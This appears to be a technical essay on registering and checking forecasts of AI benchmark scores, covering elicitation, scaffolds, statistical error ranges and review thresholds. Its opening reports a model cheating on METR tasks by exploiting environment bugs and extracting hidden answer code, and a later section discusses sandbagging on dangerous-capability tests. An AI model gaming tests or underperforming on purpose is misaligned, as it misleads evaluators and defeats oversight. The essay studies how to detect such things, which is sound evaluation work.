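Scoring rules can affect a result even more than the harness does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

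| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

On a simple test of 100 tasks, a model that solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30 would score 50 percent if cheats count as failures, 62.5 percent if the testers leave them out, and 70 percent if they count as successes. METR's estimates differ by much more than this. Leaving out the cheats removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

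None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for something the task didn't measure, though a security evaluator might well care that the model found the exploit.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the leading models. That is a sensible way to judge how dangerous a model is, but reviewers of a registered forecast can't use the expected trend to decide which of three results to believe, because doing so would hide the unexpected jumps they are looking for.

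### What to register

The developer has to write down at least the conditions in this table. The right-hand column shows what the company might have registered for Larch 2.

| Condition | What to fix | Entry for Larch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoint, reasoning effort, safeguards on or off | Release candidate, high effort, safeguards off |
| Test set | Version, public or private tasks, exclusions | Version 2, all 400 private tasks |
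| Prompts | Exact wording and any worked examples | Deposited file, no worked examples |
| Tools | Everything the model can use | Command line and file editor, no internet |
| Scaffold | Software version, and what the model remembers between steps | Same version as for Larch 1, reasoning kept |
| Fine-tuning | Any extra training for the test | None |
| Attempts | How many, and how testers choose the answer that counts | One |
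| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and money | 2 million tokens, two hours and $20 per task |
| Cheating | Definition, method of detection, effect on the score | Staff check every success; cheats count as failures |
| Broken runs | Which faults allow a repeat | One repeat after a server failure |

The list of fixed conditions should include the method of detecting cheating, because a better detector lowers the score under METR's standard rule. Prompt wording can also affect the score, since METR believes it influences how often models cheat.

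ARC Prize already handles part of this list well. For each model, it publishes a configuration file with the reasoning level and token limits. It leaves extra tools such as code execution off unless the file lists them. It also posts replays of the ARC-AGI-3 games so outsiders can see what the model did.

A company registering a forecast before training may not know which settings its next model will offer. It can register a rule instead, such as "the default reasoning effort for paying customers on the day of release". A rule is less exact than a specific setting, but it still prevents the company from trying several settings and picking the one that fits the forecast.

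### What better elicitation is worth

Researchers have tried to put elicitation on the same scale as training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it a web browser or having it choose among many candidate answers. They expressed each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*:

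Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

*C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C′* is the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy picked the best. This system beat a model with 175 billion parameters that didn't use the technique and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning used about 0.05 percent of the original training compute.

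Suppose a benchmark score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 then raises the score about 70 percent as much as a tenfold increase does, because the base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7. A company that forecasts the effect of ten times more compute and then adopts the technique as well would see about 1.7 times the gain it predicted.

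These figures are historical and can't simply be added to a forecast for a current model. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most techniques helped only in particular fields. One technique was asking a model to think step by step, which developers now train their models to do.

Recent cases suggest that elicitation still matters a lot, at least on some tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth as many tokens produced, once the testers retained its reasoning and switched on compaction. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 percent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

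### Separating the model from the elicitation

Developers often bring out a new model together with a new scaffold. To find out how much each contributed, they have to test both models with both scaffolds. Suppose the Larch company builds a new scaffold that helps a model keep track of its earlier repairs, and gets these scores:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Larch 1 | 40% | 46% |
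| Larch 2 | 67% | 81% |

The company would probably announce a rise from 40 to 81 percent, which compares each model with its own scaffold. The table splits those 41 points as follows:

- Model: 67 − 40 = 27 points
- Elicitation: 46 − 40 = 6 points
- Interaction: 81 − 67 − 46 + 40 = 8 points

The interaction is the extra benefit from combining the new model with the new scaffold. The scaffold adds 6 points to Larch 1 and 14 to Larch 2, perhaps because only Larch 2 is good enough to use its own notes. Davidson and colleagues point to a similar pattern in step-by-step prompting, which typically helps larger models more.

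Only the 27 points should be compared with the registered forecast, which predicted a gain of 12 points with the old scaffold. The interaction has to be reported separately, because otherwise the split between model and scaffold depends on which is changed first. Changing the model first credits the model with 27 points and the scaffold with 14, while changing the scaffold first credits the model with 35 and the scaffold with 6. A company that wanted to play down a capability jump would prefer the first split because it credits less of the gain to the model.

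Interactions can also be negative. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to max added 45.2 points on the Standard harness but only 0.6 on the Provider Adapter, an interaction of −44.6. At 98 percent, the Provider Adapter score had almost no room to rise, so this result is weak evidence about whether extra reasoning helps the model once it has a good memory.

The fourth cell, the old model with the new scaffold, is easy to neglect because nobody sells that combination. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reports Astra's scores on both harnesses but Sol's only on the Standard one. OpenAI's 38.3 percent for Sol can't fill the missing cell because it comes from the public games, while the other three scores come from a restricted set. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) uses a larger version of the same design, testing five models with three scaffolds on a fixed set of tasks for AI assistants. A developer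 could run its own two-by-two test at little extra cost if it does so before retiring the old model.

### One forecast for frozen conditions, one for the best available

Frozen conditions can understate what a model can do. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, so a harness that discards this reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for. A scaffold that suits one model can also handicap its successor. Outsiders will keep improving scaffolds after the release, and for this reason Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer similar to the one in Google DeepMind's framework.

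The developer can answer the objection by registering two forecasts. One is for the frozen conditions and tests whether the developer understands its training recipe. The other is for the best elicitation available at the time of the test, and better indicates what a determined user could achieve. Pimpale and colleagues did a version of this with their low and high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, and ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses for ARC-AGI-3.

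The second forecast needs a wider range because it must also account for progress in scaffolds. Suppose the Larch company registers 46 to 58 percent for frozen conditions and 50 to 75 percent for the best available. The actual scores of 67 and 81 are surprising because both exceed their forecast ranges. If Larch 2 had scored 55 and 81, the company would have understood its pre-training and post-training reasonably well but underestimated the new scaffold, or how well the model would use it. The company would still have needed to strengthen the safeguards.

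The company also needs to define "best available", since testers can always try one more prompt. It could specify the team, the number of working days and the cut-off date. It also has to decide which scaffolds qualify. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them and their cost. He rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

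There is good reason for that line. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-made harness, and zero on an unfamiliar game. The first score mostly measures the skill of the people who wrote the harness. For a hacking test, the line might belong elsewhere, because a criminal group could also write a scaffold for one kind of target. Even then, the testers should develop the scaffold on tasks that don't count towards the score.

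### Forecasting by fine-tuning smaller models

Fine-tuning can also help forecast abilities that the small versions of a model lack altogether. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that some models too weak to beat chance on a task with an ordinary prompt could do so after fine-tuning on examples of the task. With more examples, even weaker models beat chance.

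The forecaster takes several checkpoints of a small model, fine-tunes copies of each on different amounts of data, and fits this formula to their accuracy:

Accuracy = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, where E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

*L* is the checkpoint's pre-training loss and *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples. *B* is the accuracy before any improvement, and *A* is the slope afterwards. *E(D)* is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and the constants *k*, *α* and *c* describe how that loss changes with *D*. The forecaster then sets *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should start to succeed, which the forecaster converts into compute using a scaling law for loss.

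The researchers used checkpoints with 3 billion parameters to predict when versions with 7 and 13 billion would start to succeed. They counted a prediction as correct if the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value, and their predictions met this standard on all four benchmarks. The standard would be loose for a large model. On Larch's loss curve, increasing compute from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.1, so an error of that size could mean a tenfold error in compute.

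The method also can't forecast very far ahead. It worked on MMLU and GSM8K with models trained on about a quarter of the necessary compute, and on CommonsenseQA and a test of grammatical judgment with about half. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 covered a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for problems that its small models could sometimes solve. To forecast Larch 2's capabilities at 10^25 FLOP, the company would need a model trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It could use a checkpoint from the same run, or the finished previous-generation model if its training was similar enough.

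Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2 percent. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test this on. They also warn that fine-tuning on a single task may work less well for agent tasks, which require combining many skills and which regulators increasingly care about.

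### When the score is too low

OpenAI's staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, since it had completed much longer games elsewhere. They read records of its play and found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew too long. The tripled score on the public games supports their diagnosis of weak elicitation. A company has more incentive to look for such faults when a score is disappointing than when it is flattering.

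Suppose Larch 2 had scored 30 percent instead of 67. The reviewers could first run Larch 1 again in the same setup. If its score has fallen from 40 to 25, something is wrong with the test. If it still scores 40, the problem is either Larch 2 or how well the setup suits it, and the reviewers can try the best available elicitation on Larch 2.

They should also compare Larch 2's final loss with the forecast of 1.77. A loss of 1.90 would suggest a fault in pre-training, such as damaged data or a badly chosen learning rate. On the company's curve, a model trained with about a fortieth of the compute should reach that loss. A loss close to 1.77 would rule out a fault in pre-training, but later stages of training could still have damaged a skill that the model had already acquired.

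The remaining possibility is that the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It would have to recognise that it is being tested and have some reason to score badly. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. That would make sandbagging possible, but it is not evidence that sandbagging happened.

Fine-tuning can partly check whether a model already had an ability. If a few dozen solved examples raise Larch 2's score from 30 to 60 percent, it probably had most of the ability already. But the gain wouldn't show whether the model had been holding back or had misunderstood the format. Snell and colleagues also leave open whether fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities or speeds up the learning of new ones, so it is uncertain even that Larch 2 already had most of the ability.

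The model's written reasoning may show whether it is underperforming on purpose, if the developer hasn't trained it to hide its intentions there. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding training against this text. The pattern of scores is another clue. Reviewers should worry most about a model that matches its forecasts for loss, mathematics and ordinary programming but falls far short on hacking, where a high score would bring restrictions. Until they can explain the shortfall, it would be safer to base safeguards on the forecast hacking score than on the actual one.

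## How large a miss exceeds noise and forecast error

Reviewers only need to look for faulty tests or sandbagging when a score is further from its forecast than chance would explain. The Larch company declared a tolerance range of 6 points either way without explaining how it chose that number. A defensible range has to allow for three things that separate scores from forecasts even when nothing unusual has happened.

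*Forecast error* is the amount by which the forecasting method typically misses. *Run variation* is the difference between models trained from the same recipe with different random starting values or with the data in a different order. *Sampling error* arises because a test has a limited number of questions, and a model can be lucky or unlucky with them. A forecaster expresses each as a standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. If the three are independent, their squares (the variances) add up:

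s = √(s_forecast² + s_run² + s_test²)

The *standardised miss* is the observed score minus the forecast, divided by this total:

z = (observed − forecast) / s

If misses follow a bell curve, *z* lies between −1.96 and 1.96 for 95 percent of models without a capability jump. The forecast plus or minus 1.96 × *s* is therefore a 95 percent *prediction interval*, the range that should contain 95 percent of new results from such models. Half of the remaining results fall above the interval and half below, so a trigger that responds only to scores above it has a *false-alarm rate* (the share of models without a jump that set it off) of 2.5 percent.

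### A worked range

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the sampling error of a test that marks each answer right or wrong:

s_test = √(p(1 − p) / n)

*p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. Suppose a developer forecasts 50 percent with a forecast error of 6 points, leaving out run variation for now. Six points is realistic for familiar benchmarks, since AI2's ladder forecasts for its larger model had a root-mean-square error of 5.7 points.

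| Questions | Sampling error | Total spread | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 50 ± 19.5 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 50 ± 12.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 50 ± 11.8 |

Going from 40 questions to 500 narrows the range a lot, but going from 500 to 5,000 hardly helps. At 500 questions, nearly all of the range already comes from forecast error, which only a better forecasting method can reduce. A symmetrical range is also unsuitable for forecasts near 0 or 100 percent.

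A jump has to be larger than these ranges for the developer to be fairly sure of noticing it. On a 500-question test, the developer would detect a true jump of 12.5 points only half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured jump as to enlarge it. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the jump would have to be about 18 points on that test and about 28 points on a 40-question test.

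Larch 2's test has 400 tasks, so its sampling error at the forecast score of 52 percent is 2.5 points. If the company meant 46 to 58 as a 95 percent range, it was claiming a forecast error of only 1.8 points. With a forecast error of 6 points, the range would be 39 to 65 and the standardised miss would be 2.3, so the corrected score of 67 would still be a surprise. With a forecast error of 8 points, about that of the best method in Pimpale and colleagues' comparison, the standardised miss would be 1.8 and the score would not be a surprise.

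### Questions that come in groups

The formula for sampling error treats every question as separate evidence. But MGSM, a mathematics test, asks the same 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will probably fail it in others. Miller corrects for this with a *clustered standard error*:

s_clustered² = s_test² + (1 / n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different questions *i* and *j* in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. Here *s_i* is the score on question *i*, and *s̄* is the average score on the test. When scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

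Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Many of DROP's 9,622 questions share a passage of text, so together they give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. Software benchmarks may have the same problem, because they often take many tasks from one project. If grouping doubled the sampling error on Larch's test to 5 points, the 95 percent range would widen to about 37 to 67, and Larch 2's score would fall just inside it.

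### Repeated attempts

A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers can reduce this noise by giving the model *K* attempts at each question and averaging the results:

s_test² = (V + W / K) / n

*V* is the variance due to some questions being harder than others, and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same question. Extra attempts at each question reduce only the contribution from *W*. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Two attempts cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds.

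On the 40-question test, four attempts at each question would narrow the range from ±19.5 to ±16.1 points. Adding 40 new questions would do the same with half as many answers, so a developer that can write more questions should usually do that first. If testers do use repeated attempts, they have to average them, because counting the best of four would measure a different ability from the one forecast.

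Miller advises against lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to make it give the same answer every time. In a true/false example, a temperature of zero made the model certain to get each question either right or wrong, which tripled the part of the variance that repeated attempts can't remove. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score.

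Miller treats the questions as a sample from a much larger pool. Whether that suits a registered forecast depends on how the forecaster made it. If the developer extrapolated from small models that took the same 400 tasks, an unusually hard selection would have lowered those models' scores too, so the forecast already includes part of the sampling error. An outsider who predicted the score from other benchmarks needs to allow for all of the sampling error.

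### Variation between training runs

Developers don't train a frontier model ten times to see how much its results vary, but they can get a rough estimate by testing the last 30 or so checkpoints of one run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, changing the random starting values in ten of them and the order of the data in the other ten. The benchmarks on which these models differed most were also the ones on which a single model's score moved most between its last checkpoints. Differences in this checkpoint noise accounted for 82 percent of the variation between benchmarks in how much the first ten models differed, and 86 percent for the second ten.

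On ARC-Challenge, the scores of the last 30 checkpoints covered a range of 1.7 points. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points, which would be negligible next to a forecast error of 6 points. Small models were much noisier on mathematics and programming, where checkpoint noise was large compared with the differences between models. Sampling error can't be used to estimate checkpoint noise, because Heineman and colleagues found benchmarks, such as BoolQ, with little sampling error and a lot of checkpoint noise.

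Reinforcement learning also adds variation. Khatri and colleagues adopted a margin of 2 points for the ceilings of runs with the same recipe. Treating that margin as a standard deviation would widen the range on 500 questions only from ±12.5 to ±13.1 points. But their runs were stable and used one model size, so a developer with a new method should allow a wider margin until it has repeated the reinforcement learning stage a few times on a smaller model.

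Noise also makes the forecast less accurate, but AI2's ladder study found that noise does not reliably predict forecast error. Heineman and colleagues later used small models to predict a larger model's results on 30 tasks, and noise accounted for only 43 percent of the differences in forecast error. A developer therefore has to measure forecast error separately, using its past misses.

When the researchers forecast the probability given to correct answers instead of the test score, averaging the last few checkpoints of each small model reduced the error on 20 of the 30 tasks. The error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 percent on GSM8K but rose from 7.7 to 8.9 percent on HumanEval. The company can also average the large model's checkpoints, but it releases only one of them to customers. If it releases the highest-scoring of 30 checkpoints, that checkpoint's score will probably be about two standard deviations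 above the average of the 30, and forecasters should state this in advance.

### A line through a few models

Some forecasters extend a straight line through earlier models' scores, and they often have very few models to work with. The scatter around the line understates how far off the next point may be, because the forecaster has also had to estimate the line. The standard deviation for a new model is:

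s_new = s_line × √(1 + 1/n + (x0 − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²)

*s_line* is the scatter of the *n* fitted models around the line, *x_i* is the position of each model on the horizontal axis (such as its release date or the logarithm of its compute), *x̄* is the average of the *x_i*, and *x0* is the position of the new model. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/*n* for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows quickly as the forecast reaches further ahead.

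The forecaster then multiplies by a number from the *t* distribution, which is larger than 1.96 because a few models give only a rough estimate of the scatter. The number is 12.7 for three models, 3.18 for five and 2.31 for ten. The table assumes that the models are evenly spaced and scatter around their line by 3 points, and that the forecast is for the next model in the series.

| Models on the line | 95 percent range for the next one |
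|---|---|
| 3 | ±70 points |
| 5 | ±13.8 |
| 10 | ±8.4 |
| 20 | ±6.9 |

Doubling the scatter would give a range of about ±6 in every row. That is less than half the correct width for five models, and three models are too few for the line to give a useful range. Forecasting three steps ahead instead of one widens the five-model range to ±18.4.

The scatter already includes the earlier models' sampling error and run variation, so the forecaster shouldn't add them again unless the new test has fewer questions. The formula assumes that the straight line continues, so it doesn't account for a new training stage like Larch 2's.

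### Many tests at once

Developers run dozens of benchmarks on a new model. If the company registers forecasts for 20 tests and each has a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm on the high side, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.975^20 = 40 percent

This assumes the misses are independent. If one mistake about the recipe moved every score by the same number of standard deviations, the 20 tests would amount to one test, and the chance would be 2.5 percent. The real chance is between 2.5 and 40 percent, and probably well below 40, since Ruan and colleagues found that a single component accounts for nearly 80 percent of the variation in benchmark scores.

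The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Dividing 2.5 percent among 20 tests gives each one 0.125 percent. This raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.02 standard deviations, and the upper limit on a 500-question test from 12.5 to 19.4 points. The company could instead require surprises on several tests, or combine all 20 standardised misses into one index.

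The table compares these rules for two kinds of jump, assuming that misses on different tests are independent. In a broad jump, the model is one standard deviation better than forecast on every test. In a narrow jump, it is four standard deviations better on one test and matches the forecast on the rest.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Catches broad jump | Catches narrow jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test above 1.96 | 40% | 98% | 99% |
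| Any test above 3.02 | 2.5% | 35% | 84% |
| Three or more tests above 1.96 | 1.3% | 68% | 8% |
| Index above 1.96 | 2.5% | 99% | 14% |

The index loses much of its advantage on broad jumps when the misses have a common cause. If the correlation between misses were 0.5, the index would detect the broad jump only 28 percent of the time, because a general improvement would then look much like an ordinary forecasting error.

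A company worried about both broad and narrow jumps can divide its 2.5 percent false-alarm rate, for example by giving half to the index and splitting the other half equally among four tests of dangerous abilities. The cut-offs are then 2.24 for the index and 2.73 for each of the four tests. If the misses are independent, this still catches the broad jump 99 percent of the time and a narrow jump on one of the four tests about 90 percent of the time. It would fail to catch most narrow jumps in other abilities, such as solving crosswords.

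### Looking repeatedly during training

*Certified Safe* proposes that developers test checkpoints throughout a run, but each checkpoint tested adds another chance of a false alarm. Running one test on ten checkpoints instead of one would raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 2.5 percent to as much as 22 percent. Running 20 tests on ten checkpoints would involve 200 comparisons and produce an average of five false alarms in a run with no jump.

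Forecasts for successive checkpoints usually miss in the same direction, because an error in the predicted slope affects all of them. The true rate for one test is therefore below 22 percent. The company can estimate it by applying its rule to the checkpoints of earlier runs and counting how often the rule would have triggered.

The simplest safe rule gives each of the ten looks 0.25 percent, for a cut-off of 2.81. The Larch company could also divide the total unequally, giving 1.5 percent to the first checkpoint after its new post-training stage, where it has most reason to expect trouble, and sharing the remaining 1 percent equally among the other nine. The cut-off would then be 2.17 at that checkpoint and 3.06 at the others. The company has to choose this division before the run so that it can't raise the cut-off wherever the scores turn out to be awkward.

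Requiring a high score at two checkpoints in a row would filter out brief fluctuations but delay the warning. A moving average has a similar effect. Heineman and colleagues found that smoothing the scores of partly trained models made it easier, at almost any point in training, to tell which model would finish ahead. Neither method reduces forecast error, which persists from one checkpoint to the next.

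### The record of human forecasts

All these calculations need a realistic estimate of forecast error, and the best evidence for it is how far past forecasts missed. Developers have published very few of their forecasts. Outsiders have forecast the best score that any company's model would reach, and some of them missed by very large margins.

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark results for June 2022. They expected 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 57.1 percent on MMLU. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the results were 50.3 and 68 percent, both far in the tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasting website limited how wide the distributions could be, which may explain part of the MMLU miss. The limit probably doesn't explain the MATH miss,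 since another group that faced no such limit had given about a 25 percent chance of a score above 50 percent in 2026.

The MATH result came out on the date the forecasts were for. The best score before that was about 7 percent, so the same forecast would have been slightly too high for the day before. A forecast of the industry's best score on a given date depends heavily on when results happen to come out. The MATH miss is therefore a poor guide to how wrong a developer would be about its own model, since a forecast for a particular model doesn't depend on that timing.

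Forecasters in a larger tournament in 2022 also underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI later made on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts in the field gave it 24.6 percent. Across all the tournament's subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extension of the current trend, though many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which are well suited to that method.

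In late 2025, the same institute surveyed experts about the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their median forecast for the best score in 2026 as 14 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. But according to a reader's comment under the article, the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more about 5 percent of the time, and when several such models are tested, the chance that at least one does so is higher. The forecast was probably too low, but by how much is very uncertain.

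Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate, but two of them overestimated the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. One was a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly junior and expecting rapid progress, covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The other was AI Futures Project's own scenario of very fast AI development, which the group reviews in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

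| Benchmark and date | Forecast | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | +10.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (AI 2027) | 85% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | +20.0 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
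| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | At least +19 |

Six of the eight results were above the forecast. The average miss was about 10 points upwards, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The eight forecasts are not a fair sample, because each was one that somebody thought worth writing about, but they give little support for assuming an error of 6 points across the whole industry.

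Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt observes that most novices make their 95 percent ranges too narrow. His own forecasts for June 2023, registered a year ahead, held up well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. In the 2025 survey, between 70 and 87 percent of respondents' 80 percent ranges contained the result, depending on the benchmark. That is respectable, but everyone was predicting the same five numbers, so the survey provides five tests of their judgment rather than several hundred.

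A developer with enough past forecasts would not need to assume that misses follow a bell curve. If its next forecast is no harder than its earlier ones, the chance that the result will exceed the forecast by more than in all *n* earlier cases is 1 / (*n* + 1). A false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent would therefore require 39 past forecasts. With fewer, the developer has to assume some distribution, and real misses can be much larger than a bell curve suggests, as the MATH result shows.

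### What to do about forecasts that err low

Suppose a developer's forecasts are usually too low, but it sets its range as though they were right on average. With a spread of 6.4 points and a high-side cut-off of 12.5, the false-alarm rate depends on the average miss:

| Average miss | Share of ordinary releases that trigger a review |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% |
| +5 | 12% |
| +10 | 34% |
| +15 | 65% |

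If a trigger fired for most releases, people would soon treat it as a formality. The obvious fix is to add the average past miss to the next forecast. Steinhardt's record suggests that people can learn to make this kind of correction in some form. After his forecasts for the first year missed, he identified specific sources of improvement and made much better forecasts for the second.

The objection to adding 15 points is that it makes forecasts come true without anyone learning why they were wrong. The correction may also be out of date. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster at METR, describes software predictions from January 2026 that seemed "much too conservative" by the following month. If the correction keeps growing to match faster progress, it would hide the acceleration that reviewers should notice.

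With only five past misses, the developer also has a rough estimate of its average miss, which makes the corrected forecast less certain. If those misses had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the 95 percent range for the next corrected forecast would be ±19.5 points rather than ±12.5.

The company can register both the corrected and the uncorrected forecast. It should use the corrected one to decide whether a particular model needs a review, because it is the better prediction. The uncorrected one shows whether the method is improving. If a method is as likely to miss high as low, five independent forecasts in a row will all be too low only once in 32 times. Five low forecasts in a row would therefore be a good reason to review the method itself, whatever the size of each miss, though that review needn't delay a release.

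### Choosing the cut-off by cost

The 95 percent range is a convention from scientific research and was not designed for deciding whether to delay an AI model. A developer can work out a cut-off by weighing the consequences of a needless review against those of a missed jump.

Suppose one release in ten contains a jump, and every jump is 15 points. The spread of ordinary misses is 6.4 points, as on the 500-question test, and the forecasts are right on average. A needless review costs $2 million in staff time and delay. Missing a jump costs on average $40 million more than reviewing it. That average includes the many missed jumps that would do no harm and the reviews that would find nothing useful.

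The company should hold a review whenever the expected cost of skipping it is greater:

q × LR × H > (1 − q) × R

Here *q* is the chance of a jump before the test, *H* is the cost of missing one, and *R* is the cost of a needless review. *LR*, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the observed miss is if there has been a jump than if there hasn't. For bell curves with the same spread *s* and a jump of size *J*, the inequality gives this cut-off:

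cut-off = J/2 + (s²/J) × ln(((1 − q) × R) / (q × H))

With the numbers above, the cut-off is 7.5 + 2.73 × ln(0.45), or 5.3 points above the forecast. That is 0.83 standard deviations, far below the usual 1.96.

| Policy | Needless reviews per 100 releases | Missed jumps per 100 releases | Average cost per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never review | 0 | 10 | $4.0 million |
| Review above +12.5 points | 2 | 3.5 | $1.4 million |
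| Review above +5.3 points | 18 | 0.6 | $0.6 million |
| Review every release | 90 | 0 | $1.8 million |

The lower cut-off produces far more false alarms than the conventional one but still costs less than half as much. Under it, a company with five releases a year would hold about one unnecessary review annually, which seems tolerable.

The costs and probabilities are guesses, and the probability of a jump is the hardest to estimate. If only one release in 50 contained a jump, the cut-off would rise to about 10 points, still below the conventional one. If a missed jump cost $200 million, the cut-off would fall to about 1 point, and the company would review nearly half of its ordinary models.

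The conventional cut-off of 12.5 points would be the cheapest choice only if a missed jump cost about $3 million. A company might well reach that figure if it counted only its own losses, because it would pay for every delay while other people would bear most of the damage from a dangerous model. A regulator that lets developers choose their own cut-offs should therefore ask them to register the costs they assumed too.

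A developer can also use two thresholds. At 5 points above the forecast, it could repeat the test and check that the conditions matched the registered ones, which might take a few days. It could delay the release only for scores above a higher threshold, which in the Larch example is 63 percent, or 11 points above the forecast. With a forecast error of 6 points, about 5 percent of ordinary models would score above that threshold, while more than a third would fall outside the declared range of 46 to 58.

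## Saturated tests and scores that jump

Under all these cut-offs, a percentage point counts the same at every score. That is a fair approximation in the middle of the scale, but near the top or bottom a model can improve a great deal while its score hardly moves. Tests that give credit only for a perfect result cause a related problem, because scores can stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise sharply.

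### Near the top of the scale

To compare gains at different scores, statisticians convert each score *p* to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In Epoch AI's formula for a model's expected score, the log-odds of the score equal α(C − D), so they rise linearly with the model's capability *C*. A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 95 percent has 2.94 and 98 percent has 3.89. If the formula holds, a rise from 95 to 98 percent takes as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50 to 72 percent.

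| Score before | Score after the same gain | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 12% | 7 |
| 20% | 39% | 19 |
| 50% | 72% | 22 |
| 80% | 91% | 11 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

On ARC-AGI, each of these gains would correspond to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, that is nearly a doubling of the length of task that models can complete, yet the score could rise by only three percentage points.

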